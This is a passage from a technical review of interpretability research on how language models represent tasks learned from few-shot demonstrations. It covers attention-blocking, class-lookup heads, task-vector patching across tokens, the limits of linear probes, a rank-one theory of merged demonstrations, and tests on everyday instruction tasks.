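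To test the steps, they blocked the corresponding attention in all layers of Llama 3 8B, which normally scored 68.6%. Blocking the same number of random connections lowered the score by less than two points in each case.

| Attention blocked | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its separator | −30.6 |
| Query text to its separator | −28.4 |
| Separator to label token | −3.4 |
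| Label tokens to the query's separator | −10.2 |
| For comparison: no demonstrations | −17.9 |

The third row is a problem for the proposed route, because if texts reached their labels mainly through the separator, blocking that connection should hurt performance much more. The label token can also attend to the text directly, and Bakalova and colleagues found that this connection was largely sufficient in Gemma. The fourth row shows that the labels matter, but the model still did better than it did without demonstrations, so it must get some of the demonstrations' benefit another way. Cho and colleagues acknowledge such bypasses and suggest that the query's separator may also read results from earlier separators.

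The search is also imprecise. More than half of the heads that read the labels did not reliably favour the correct ones. According to Cho and colleagues, most heads copy labels almost at random, which biases the model towards the most common label in the prompt.

### A lookup by class

Gao and Gao provide stronger causal evidence for a lookup, using invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen 3 4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the label token after it. That token then holds both the class and the label, such as "complaint" and "bar". About ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the query with these stored classes and copy the labels of those that match.

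The model's answer depends on the class of a demonstration's sentence, not its wording. Gao and Gao measured how much higher the correct label's log-probability was than the other label's, in nats. A difference of 2 means the correct label is about seven times as likely. Replacing one sentence with another of the same class and length changed this difference by 0.08, while replacing it with a sentence from the other class lowered it by 2.87. This is consistent with the string-length experiment, in which the later layers didn't need the exact length.

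They describe the lookup with a formula for how much attention a head pays to the matching labels:

$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + R}$$

$N$ is the number of demonstrations, $n$ is how many match the query's class, $L$ is the head's preference for a match, and $R$ is the total attention to the rest of the prompt, including the first token. If six of twelve demonstrations are complaints and the query is also a complaint, then $N = 12$ and $n = 6$. With invented values of $L = 2$ and $R = 20$, the matching labels get $44.3/70.3$, or 63%, of the attention, and the other six labels get 9%. The head therefore mostly copies "bar". If the query were a compliment, the same head would mostly copy "foo".

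When fitted separately to each head, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen 3 4B. It failed on prompts with 18 demonstrations, where it overestimated the attention to matching labels in over 90% of heads. On those prompts, the heads spread a roughly fixed amount of attention over more labels.

Gao and Gao found no step in which the model fits a rule to the examples, and conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval. The setting is narrow, with two classes, short sentences and at most twelve demonstrations in the main experiments. The lookup works only for classes that the model already represents. For instance, the model never learned to use whether a word has an even number of letters, however many examples the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class information into the hidden states by hand, accuracy on such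 prompts rose from 50% to 71%.

### Successive steps and real conflicts

For the capitals task, the findings on local and global vectors describe successive steps. Bakalova and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, examples mostly exchange information in the lower half of the model, and information mostly moves from the examples to the last separator in the middle and upper layers. They also found that the ten heads per task that contribute most to a function vector largely belonged to the connections from the answer tokens to the last separator. A function vector is thus at least partly the output of these heads when they collect the local information, and a global task vector taken after them would include that output. The same order could explain why Cheng and Zhang could switch some tasks by replacing all the output tokens in an early layer but not in a late one.

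Cho and colleagues disagree with Bakalova and colleagues about whether the last separator attends more to examples that resemble the query. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the vectors that determine this attention with vectors from prompts for the same task that used different words. Accuracy changed by at most four points on any of the five tasks. For capitals with ten examples, it was 80% before the swap and 81% after. The last separator's attention apparently doesn't depend on which examples resemble the query.

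The difference probably comes from the tasks. A country that resembles Germany is no more useful than any other for showing that the prompt asks for capitals, but the demonstrations most similar to a film review are likely to share its label. The query clearly matters in Gao and Gao's prompts, where two heads in Qwen 3 4B write the query's class into the last arrow. Patching in those heads' outputs from a query of the other class reproduced 40% of the change in the margin caused by switching the query. Running Bakalova and colleagues' swap on classification prompts would test this explanation directly.

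Both a collected task and a lookup involve some summarizing before the query. An answer token can't attend to later text, so whatever it stores about its demonstration can't depend on the query. In the equation $T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$, the summary $\mathcal{A}(S)$ could therefore be a list with one entry per demonstration instead of a single vector. The lookup is then close to a nearest-neighbour method, except that it compares classes instead of the original sentences.

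Whether the model can do without the list of demonstrations seems to depend on what they teach it. One vector can carry a familiar relation such as naming capitals, but the model still looks up invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" in the list after the query has arrived. String length is harder to classify because the local vectors usually work better there, but the averaged global vector's success in Pythia 12B suggests that some models can also use such a rule from a single hidden state.

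## Does the task representation last through the prompt and the answer?

After a model infers the task from the first few demonstrations, it could keep a representation of the task at every later token or form a new one each time it has to answer. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by tracking the representation through whole prompts and into the answers. They used the pretrained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion.

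### Two tests at the same tokens

Each demonstration in their prompts has the form "Q: Germany", followed on the next line by "A: Berlin". Five format tokens are the same in every demonstration: "Q", the colon after it, the line break, "A" and the colon after that. The model predicts the answer at the second colon, so Hendel and colleagues would take a task vector from this separator token.

Li and colleagues ran two tests at each format token. They used linear classifiers to decode which of 14 simple tasks the model was doing. They also patched the token's hidden state into a prompt without demonstrations, and they call the representation transferable if the model then performed the task.

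For the patching test, they took the hidden states from prompts with a dummy query and placed each one at the same token of the zero-shot prompt, so a state from "A" replaced the one at "A". They repeated the search for the best layer for every token, using 50 queries per task, because a token could otherwise have failed only because its best layer differs from that of the final colon. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. This lowers the scores on antonyms and translation, where several answers can be right, but it affects all tokens alike.

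### Readable almost everywhere, usable before an answer

Once the prompt contained a full demonstration, the classifiers could identify the task at almost every token. The table shows their accuracy at the eighth demonstration, in a middle layer of each Gemma 3 model. Random guessing would be about 7% accurate.

| Model and layer | "Q" | Colon after "Q" | Line break | "A" | Colon after "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
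| 4B, layer 14 | 96% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| 12B, layer 23 | 96% | 100% | 99% | 93% | 98% |
| 27B, layer 29 | 95% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 99% |

Accuracy was lower in some other layers, but it never fell below 74% at any of these tokens.

Patching gave a very different result. Hidden states from the colon before an answer usually restored much of the model's few-shot accuracy, while those from most other format tokens restored little. The model predicts an answer at the colon before each demonstration's answer, not only at the end of the prompt, so a transferable representation appears there, is mostly missing at the next "Q", and returns at the next colon before an answer. Li and colleagues describe this representation as "just-in-time".

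Function vectors showed the same pattern in Qwen 3, working mainly when taken from the colon before the answer. In Gemma 3, they failed to make the models perform the tasks at all. Li and colleagues suspect that the added vector has too little effect because of how these models normalize their hidden states and how large those states grow in later layers. The evidence that the two methods agree therefore comes only from Qwen 3.

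### More demonstrations, and two counting tasks

The vector at the colon combines information from several demonstrations. Li and colleagues extracted vectors after 0 to 32 demonstrations, and for 12 of the 14 tasks in Gemma 3, vectors extracted after more demonstrations restored more accuracy. Few-shot accuracy also rose, so the ratio between restored and few-shot accuracy stayed fairly stable. Kwon and colleagues found no such gain in text classification, but they started from 10 demonstrations, and most of the gain may come before that.

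In Gemma 3, the vectors generally also became shorter and varied less between prompts with more demonstrations. In some Qwen 3 models, both their length and variance tended to increase. The vectors in Qwen 3 didn't necessarily become less consistent, because doubling the length of every vector quadruples the variance without making the tasks harder to tell apart. The TDNV of Jiang and colleagues avoids this problem.

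The two exceptions in Gemma 3 were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. When counting colours, for example, the answer to "snake, gold, indigo" is "two". Models of all three sizes improved substantially at both tasks as the prompt grew, but even after 32 demonstrations the task vector recovered less than half of their few-shot accuracy. Task vectors also failed on both tasks in Qwen 3.

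The hidden state does identify these tasks, so the problem has another cause. At layer 29 of the 27B model, the classifier was right 99.4% of the time at the colon before the answer. Even if all its errors had been on one of the 14 tasks, it would have recognized that task more than 90% of the time.

Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which one vector may not be able to trigger. A similar task supports this explanation. When Gemma 3 had to give the position of the only colour in a list ("monkey, oryx, white" → "third"), the vector did transfer. The lists contain the same kinds of words, but the model only has to find one item rather than check all three and add up the results. However, Qwen 3 also failed to reach half of its few-shot accuracy on English-to-French translation and on choosing the first of five words. Neither task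 involves counting, so the explanation can't cover every failure.

The patch may also erase useful information. By the middle layers, the hidden state at the colon after "lime, newt, bunny" may already contain partial results about the three words, and the patch replaces it with a state from a prompt about other words. Li and colleagues suggest that adding a vector to the hidden state instead of replacing it may work better on such tasks.

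### Answers with several parts

Li and colleagues tested how long a task vector's influence lasts by patching it into the colon before the answer, letting the model write several words, and scoring each word separately. Some tasks repeated one operation, such as finding three antonyms ("fall, everybody, intact" → "rise, nobody, broken"). Others rearranged a list, for instance by reversing it. Six tasks mixed different operations. In one, the model had to give an antonym, a capital and a French translation ("upper, Greece, artists" → "lower, Athens, artistes").

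A single vector could sustain repeated and list tasks to some extent, but its effect weakened as the answer went on. In the mixed tasks, it supported only the first part.

A repeated task has an advantage that doesn't come from the vector. Once the model has written "rise" for "fall", the text contains an example of an antonym, which the model can use for the next word. In the mixed task, "lower" gives no hint that "Greece" should become "Athens". The better results on repeated tasks therefore don't prove that the vector contains instructions for all three words. A test could separate the two explanations by forcing the model to begin with an unrelated word and checking whether it still gives an antonym for the second word.

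In an ordinary few-shot run, the model has little need to store the later parts of the answer at the colon, because it can attend to the demonstrations again when it reaches the comma after "lower". Only the patched run, which has no demonstrations, shows that the colon's vector isn't enough. Still, that vector seems to reflect the wider context, because the vector for an antonym on its own can differ from the vector for an antonym that begins a longer answer.

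Li and colleagues then patched the commas in the model's answer, taking the replacement either from the colon of a few-shot prompt or from the matching comma in the demonstrated answers. The table gives accuracy on the part right after the patched comma, averaged over the mixed tasks.

| Model | Vector from the colon | Vector from the matching comma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% |
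| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% |

The matching comma thus carries much of what the model needs for the next part, but almost nothing for the parts after that, where accuracy stayed below 2%. A larger benchmark of multi-part tasks gave consistent results. Accuracy with the comma vectors was lower than with task vectors for single tasks. Li and colleagues say the model may need information from both the colon and the comma to perform a later part.

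Kwon and colleagues found that the effect of demonstrations also changes within longer texts. They applied their fitted matrix $W$, which corrects the final hidden state according to the query, to translation, summaries and maths problems in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted $W$ to the hidden states before either the first token or every token of the answer, and applied it at either the first token or every token.

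| $W$ fitted to | $W$ applied at | Translation (BLEU) | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Maths (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No $W$, no demonstrations | – | 28.4 | 22.9 | 22.3% |
| First token | First token | 30.5 | 26.0 | 20.4% |
| First token | Every token | 17.2 | 21.0 | 1.6% |
| Every token | Every token | 29.9 | 25.9 | 28.6% |
| No $W$, with demonstrations | – | 35.7 | 36.1 | 49.7% |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. A correction fitted to the first token worsened performance on all three tasks when the model applied it throughout the answer. The demonstrations therefore contribute something different at the start of an answer than they do later. Even the best variant for each task closed less than a third of the gap to the few-shot score. These results concern the final layer, so they are weaker evidence about how the middle layers represent the task.

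A single vector can shape a long answer if the whole answer calls for the same behaviour. In one test in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, the model had to favour short-term rewards when answering questions. A language model rated the written answers higher when they were produced with a trained vector than when they were produced with demonstrations.

### What a classifier can show

Like the clusters of task vectors, high classifier accuracy may only reflect the different words in prompts for different tasks. Even the colour-counting and colour-locating tasks, which have similar inputs, have different answers ("two" or "third"). *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check, in which researchers train a classifier on labels randomly assigned to words. If it learns the random labels as easily as the real ones, high accuracy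 on the real ones is weak evidence that the hidden states represent the concept.

Li and colleagues instead trained classifiers on nine list tasks with a shared vocabulary, including choosing the first, middle or last of five words. Input length and answer length are also the same across these three tasks, so they differ only in which word the answer repeats.

Shared labels can also make task vectors look more general than they are. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, a vector trained on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, scored 46% on RTE, a similar dataset with the same labels ("true" and "false"), and close to zero on five other tasks. Guessing between two labels would be right about half the time, so the vector seems to have transferred the labels but not the ability to choose between them.

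The same direction in the hidden state can also change its meaning as the text goes on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers. After an instruction to give opposite answers and a few examples, the classifier rated false answers as more factual than true ones. When they added such reversed prompts to the training data, the new classifier remained fairly stable on general science questions, but it still reversed on questions about the model's consciousness after a long conversation on that topic.

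The original experiment identified the task with a separate classifier for every token, so each classifier could have relied on a different encoding of the task. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the four other format tokens and tested them on the colon before the answer, at layer 29 of Gemma 3 27B. The classifiers identified every task correctly outside the list tasks. On the list tasks, they were right 75% of the time, or 81% when the training data left out the first colon, while guessing would be right about 6% of the time. So the information about the task has largely the same form across tokens within a prompt.

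That form overlaps only partly with the transferable representation. Li and colleagues took the 20 directions in which the transferable vectors varied most and measured how much of each classifier's direction lay within the space they span. The share was 40–60% for most tasks but only 10–25% for the list tasks. When they reduced the vectors to these 20 directions, the classifiers' accuracy fell from 75% to 35% on the list tasks but stayed close to 100% on the others.

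A classifier may rely on information in the hidden states that the model hardly uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that detects truthfulness from the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to split these states into features, then compared the features that aligned best with the classifier with those that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features were in both groups. Removing these shared features changed 13–27% of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Removing an equal number of features that only the classifier used changed 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

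Li and colleagues call the persistent task information "inert", which goes further than their evidence. They showed that patching it into another prompt usually doesn't make the model perform the task, but they didn't show that the model can do without it. To test that, they would have to remove the information at "Q" or the line break in a few-shot run and see whether accuracy falls.

How easily a task can be read from the hidden states partly predicts how well its task vector will work. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) found that vectors were more effective for tasks whose hidden states formed clearly separate groups. After ten demonstrations, the logical operations AND and OR formed such groups, but XOR and XNOR did not. Clear separation doesn't guarantee an effective vector, though, as the counting tasks in Gemma 3 show.

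### Does the patch fail because of the vector or the token?

A hidden state from "Q" can fail the patching test even if it contains the task in usable form. The patch places the state at the "Q" of the zero-shot prompt, so the task can reach the final colon only through attention to that token in later layers. The relevant attention heads may not attend to that "Q" if they normally get the task from other tokens, such as those in the answers.

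To test this, Li and colleagues patched hidden states from other format tokens into the final colon. States from the colon after "Q" helped restore some tasks. This colon comes before the query, so its hidden state can't contain information about the query. In these cases, the model had already formed a usable summary of the task.

They also moved vectors in the opposite direction, from the colon before the answer to other tokens. This worked for some tasks, particularly in Qwen 3, where several tokens could pass the task on. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* found that its trained vectors also worked at the fourth token of the prompt, which is stronger evidence that position alone doesn't prevent a vector from working. The difference between tokens where the task can be read and tokens that can transfer it is therefore less sharp than the first patching results suggest.

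Li and colleagues caution that their conclusions depend on patching one token at one layer, which can miss a task representation that is spread more widely. They recommend repeating the experiments with methods that intervene at several layers. Patching between matching tokens also can't test the local task vectors that Zheng and colleagues found at the demonstrations' answer tokens, because a zero-shot prompt has no answer token to overwrite.

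## Which tasks can a single vector not carry?

A task vector recovers little of the few-shot accuracy on counting, on answers that mix several operations, and, in many models, on categorization by a rule such as string length. Separate experiments found these failures without a theory that predicted them. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers such a theory, based on the conjecture that a task vector acts like a single demonstration distilled from all those in the prompt.

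They first called this the linear combination conjecture, because the distilled demonstration is a weighted sum of the real ones. In the running example, the vector would hold a blend of "Apple" and "Lime" paired with a blend of "Red" and "Green". A task vector should then not be able to encode a task that no single pair can convey, however many demonstrations went into the vector.

### How demonstrations merge in a linear model

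The idea comes from a small transformer made only of linear attention layers. Each prompt has its own task, a hidden matrix $W$. Every demonstration satisfies $y_i = W x_i$, and the model has to predict $W x$ for a new $x$.

Each demonstration takes up three tokens: the input, an arrow and the output. Every hidden state has two halves, one for inputs and one for outputs. With one column per token, the prompt looks like this:

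$$\begin{bmatrix} x_1 & 0 & 0 & \cdots & x_n & 0 & 0 & x & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & y_1 & \cdots & 0 & 0 & y_n & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The arrows start out empty, and the model writes its prediction into the empty token at the end.

The first layer does two things. It copies each input onto the output token of the same demonstration, which then holds the complete pair $(x_i, y_i)$. It also writes a weighted sum of all the pairs into each arrow:

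$$\theta = \Big(\alpha_1 \sum_i \beta_i x_i,\;\; \alpha_2 \sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)$$

The later layers estimate $W$ by a procedure similar to gradient descent, using every column that contains a pair as a training example. An arrow now has the same form as a real demonstration, so these layers use it as another example. They still do so when the arrow is patched into a prompt with no demonstrations.

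Dong and colleagues prove that models with this structure include points where the gradient of the training loss is as close to zero as we like. Training could therefore settle at such a point, though they don't prove that it must. They also trained such models on four-dimensional inputs, and the learned weights showed the predicted pattern.

According to the theory, however, the model gains little from building these sums. Linear models did no better on prompts with arrows than on prompts without them. The sums reduce the loss only if training randomly deletes tokens, because they then serve as a backup for lost demonstrations. Many language models are trained without such deletions. Dong and colleagues suggest that position encodings and normalization disturb the hidden states in a similar way, but this is a guess about large models.

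### Why one merged pair is a weak description of a task

With all the demonstrations available, a one-layer model estimates the task, up to a scaling factor, as

$$\hat W = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

After the patch, only the merged pair is left, and the estimate becomes

$$W' = \Big(\sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top}$$

This is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row, so for any query the result is a multiple of that column. The query determines only the size and sign of the multiple.

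Take a task that switches the case of a letter, with (1, 0) standing for "a" and (0, 1) for "A". The demonstrations are "a → A" and "A → a". Using both separately, the model gets

$$\hat W = \begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0&1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and back again, as it should. If the arrow merges them with weights of one half, the merged input and the merged output are both (0.5, 0.5), and

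$$W' = \begin{bmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0.5\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{bmatrix}$$

For the query "a", the result is (0.25, 0.25), so "a" and "A" get the same score. The merged pair still identifies the letter, but not which case to use.

Other weights don't solve the problem exactly. Suppose a rank-one matrix $W = ab^\top$ sends a nonzero vector $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$. Both $x$ and $y$ are outputs of $W$, so both are multiples of $a$, and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then

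$$x = Wy = W(cx) = c\,Wx = c\,y = c^2 x$$

and $c$ must be 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore swap two vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites. In those two cases it can, since $xx^\top/\|x\|^2$ sends $x$ to itself and its negative sends $x$ to $-x$.

### Mappings that run in both directions

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on a real model by combining ordinary tasks with their inverses. For example, the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" mixes uppercasing and lowercasing, and the correct answer is "d". Each query has one correct answer, whereas those in the mixed prompts of Xiong and colleagues had several.

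The table shows accuracy for LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model, with ten demonstrations per prompt. Each pair of numbers gives few-shot accuracy, then task-vector accuracy.

| Mapping | Forward | Backward | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| English and Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
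| English and Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 |
| Present and gerund | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Present and past | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
| Present and past perfect | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.94 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| Copying | – | – | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 / 0.73 |

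The case task gives the clearest result. LLaMA 7B performs it perfectly from demonstrations and almost perfectly from a vector for either direction alone, but the vector for the mixed task gives the right answer only 55% of the time. The errors also fit the two-letter example, because the model produced the right letter in the wrong case.

Several other rows are weaker evidence. In three of the mixed tasks, even few-shot accuracy is below 0.60, so a low score with the vector is unsurprising. For instance, a model that always translated into French would get about half the queries right without having learned the two-way task. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* found that the quality of a task's encoding in the hidden states predicts few-shot accuracy in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. If LLaMA 7B encodes a mixed task badly, a patch can transfer little information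 about it.

Poor few-shot performance doesn't account for the whole drop, though. The vector kept 51–67% of few-shot accuracy on the eight mixed tasks above copying in the table, but at least 84% on the same mappings in a single direction, with one exception at 69%. This means the vector loses something specifically when a task runs in both directions.

The theory allows two exceptions, copying and antonyms. Copying has $y = x$, and Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as the case $y = -x$. But a language model seems unlikely to store "happy" as the exact negative of "sad", since both are adjectives that describe moods. A simpler explanation is that "give the opposite" is the same instruction for both words. The model doesn't have to determine which direction applies, but it does when a query might be English or French.

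### Does a language model have the same limit?

Models can give many different answers with a single task vector, which the rank-one argument, taken literally, rules out. With a single vector for uppercasing, LLaMA 7B answered 91% of queries correctly, and models using task vectors for capitals name many different cities. If every result were a multiple of one column, a model could produce at most two different answers, because one answer would score highest for every query that gives a positive multiple and another for every query that gives a negative multiple.

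Language models avoid this limit because their weights already store which capital belongs to which country, so the vector only has to select that knowledge. A linear model that must learn a new matrix from every prompt has no such store. In their synthetic test of task vectors, Dong and colleagues used only tasks whose true matrix had rank one, where a single vector could succeed. On those tasks, the vector did about as well as one real demonstration.

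The swap itself is possible with one merged pair if the model can also use a copy of the query. Suppose that the arrow combines "a → A" and "A → a" with weights of 1 and −1. The merged input is then (1, −1) and the merged output (−1, 1). Applying the resulting matrix to "a" and adding the query back gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

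which is exactly "A". The same calculation turns "A" into "a". The linear model can't do this, because it keeps inputs and outputs in separate halves of the hidden state. In a language model, "a" and "A" share one space, and each layer adds its result to what is already there. So the rank-one result is a fact about a particular simple model, and it doesn't establish that a single vector in LLaMA is unable to carry "switch the case".

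The low score might instead come from how the experimenters extracted the vector. In "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the dummy query is an uppercase letter. By the middle layers, the representation at the last arrow may already encode that this particular answer should be lowercase. Patching that vector into a prompt with the query "e" would then produce the right letter in the wrong case. If half of the dummy queries and half of the real ones are uppercase, this would happen about half the time, which fits the observed 55% as well as the rank-one theory does.

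The two explanations predict different errors. If the vector blends both directions, the model should split the probability between "e" and "E" for every query, whereas if the vector encodes only lower case, the model should put most of the probability on "e" every time. Accuracy can't distinguish the explanations, but they could be tested by comparing the full output probabilities, in the way Kwon and colleagues propose, or by sorting the answers by the case of the dummy query.

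It would also be useful to train a vector on the two-way task with the method from *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*. If a trained vector could switch the case in both directions, the limit would come from how vectors are extracted. That paper also found that a vector's effect on later hidden states is largely linear, which gives linear models some support. But it measured how the final state depends on the vector, while the rank-one argument is about how the answer depends on the query.

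### Is a task vector worth one demonstration?

Results from Dong and colleagues also allow a more direct check of the conjecture. They tested LLaMA 13B on 33 tasks, extracting each vector from a prompt with ten demonstrations. The table compares the vector alone with small numbers of real demonstrations.

| Type of task | Task vector alone | 1 demonstration | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations |
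|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 68.8% | 69.5% | 78.8% | 84.8% |
| Algorithmic | 86.2% | 73.7% | 85.1% | 88.1% |
| Translation | 73.5% | 57.8% | 75.7% | 83.3% |
| Linguistic | 85.2% | 56.2% | 76.8% | 88.9% |
| Two-way | 50.7% | 44.8% | 56.5% | 67.2% |

The vector performs almost exactly as well as one demonstration on knowledge tasks, and better than two on linguistic tasks such as plurals and verb forms. So if a task vector is a demonstration, it must often be a much better one than a random pair from the prompt. The conjecture's newer name, "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations", fits these results better than the old one, but it is also vaguer, because a "representative" demonstration that outperforms two real ones is hard to distinguish from a summary of the task.

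Saliency maps from a pretrained model agree with the order of events in the theory. At layer 10, each output token mainly received information from its own pair. At layer 12, the last arrow received information from all the output tokens, and patching worked best at layer 13. Changing a late demonstration also altered the vector more than changing an early one, as the theory predicts when tokens can attend only to earlier ones. This uneven weighting would also explain Jiang and colleagues' finding that late errors do the most harm. But the same layer order would appear in any model whose last arrow collects information from the answers, whether it adds up the pairs or computes something more complicated.

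The theory explains why GPT-J's vector for capitals projects onto typical answers such as "London" and "Paris", since half of the vector would be a weighted sum of outputs. It doesn't explain why the projections from LLaMA 13B include task labels such as "translate".

### Injecting several vectors

If one vector is one demonstration, several vectors should be several demonstrations. Dong and colleagues tried this by leaving a few real demonstrations in the prompt and patching a separate task vector into every arrow, not just the last. With four demonstrations there are five arrows, so this takes five vectors from five different ten-demonstration prompts. These are the results for the two-way tasks in LLaMA 13B:

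| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at all arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | – |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors added only one or two points of accuracy, which is about how much repeated runs vary, although the gain appeared in every row and, to a smaller degree, in Pythia 12B. On the other kinds of task, the extra vectors sometimes lowered accuracy slightly. Adding one real demonstration to a single vector helped far more, raising accuracy from 50.7% to 60.4%.

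This result is disappointing for the simple form of the conjecture, which predicts that five merged demonstrations should describe a two-way task much better than one. Dong and colleagues attribute the small gain to the direction of attention. In their linear model every arrow can attend to the whole prompt, but in a language model only the last arrow can. The conflict experiment by Hendel and colleagues suggests that the language model relies mostly on that last arrow, so it may not use the vectors at the earlier ones.

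### Three thousand everyday tasks

The tasks so far have short, checkable answers. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) tests task vectors on the kinds of requests people make of a chatbot. Its tasks come from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with sample inputs and outputs. A language model discarded the instructions that couldn't support 30 different, checkable examples. For example, it discarded "Answer this question with a yes or no" because the sample question asked about the user's plans for tomorrow. Two Qwen models wrote at least 30 input-output pairs for each of the remaining 3,096 tasks.

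Each prompt contained seven pairs, with an eighth as the test. Many of the tasks, such as rewriting a sentence with a hyperbole, have no single right answer, so another language model graded each output from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness. All the experiments used Llama 3 8B.

In a sample of 1,000 tasks, patching worked best at layer 15 of 32, close to the middle as in earlier work. Tasks that began with verbs like "convert", "classify" or "analyze" showed a clear peak there. For tasks that began with "edit" or "describe", the choice of layer made almost no difference. Even at layer 15, the average correctness grade across all tasks was below 3 out of 10.

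The average doesn't show how the vector changed individual outputs. Given a sentence about a novel set in a dystopian future, the model without a vector paraphrased it in English. With the vector, it translated the sentence well into French, as it did when given demonstrations. The vector also made the model classify "World Cup football results" as sports and turn "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water."

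The vector failed completely on other tasks. When the task was to sort items by type, the few-shot model labelled a banana as a fruit, a pen as a writing instrument and a shark as an animal. With the vector, the model listed the same three words in different orders. When the task was to mark the parts of speech in a sentence, the model with the vector repeated the sentence.

Format grades were consistently higher than correctness grades. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the vector may encode the instruction to choose from a set of classes without encoding what each class means.

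The test covers only one model, and a language model graded the outputs, which is less reliable than comparing them with known answers. Grouping tasks by the first word of the instruction is also crude, since "Given" and "Generate" can introduce almost anything, and more than half of the tasks fell under "other". But the tasks vary so widely that it is hard to blame the failures on an unlucky selection.

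### A separate vector for each part

Tikhonov and colleagues consider two reasons why a vector might fail on a complex task. Noise might obscure the information in the vector, or the vector might lack some of the information the task needs. They favour the second explanation, and think that many everyday tasks consist of subtasks, each with its own vector.

To test this, they wrote descriptions of cars for sale and had the language model extract each car's colour, city and model in a fixed format, such as {"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}. The few-shot prompt contained seven examples of this conversion.

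They then let the model write an answer without demonstrations. At each token of this answer, they tried each hidden state from the last demonstration's answer, one at a time and always at layer 15. In the published example, the state at the colon before the demonstration's colour made the model write the right colour for the new car, and the state at the colon before the city did the same for the new city. The states were not interchangeable. For example, the state at the colon before "Berlin" did not help the model find a colour.

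A larger test measured the average probability of the correct next token on 100 pairs of prompts. The ordinary task vector comes from the arrow, and the matching vector comes from the corresponding token in the demonstration's answer.

| Token to predict | No vector | Vector at the arrow | Matching vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
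| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The ordinary task vector made almost no difference to any of these tokens. The cities and models were fairly probable even without a vector, because the preceding text already contained part of the answer and showed the format.

The rows for the colour, city and model of the car are better evidence that the state contains an instruction than the rows for the attribute names. "Color" is the same word in every demonstration, so a state copied from just before it might contain the word itself. The colour of the car changes from one description to the next, so a state copied from just before "green" can lead to "red" only if it makes the model retrieve the colour from the new description.

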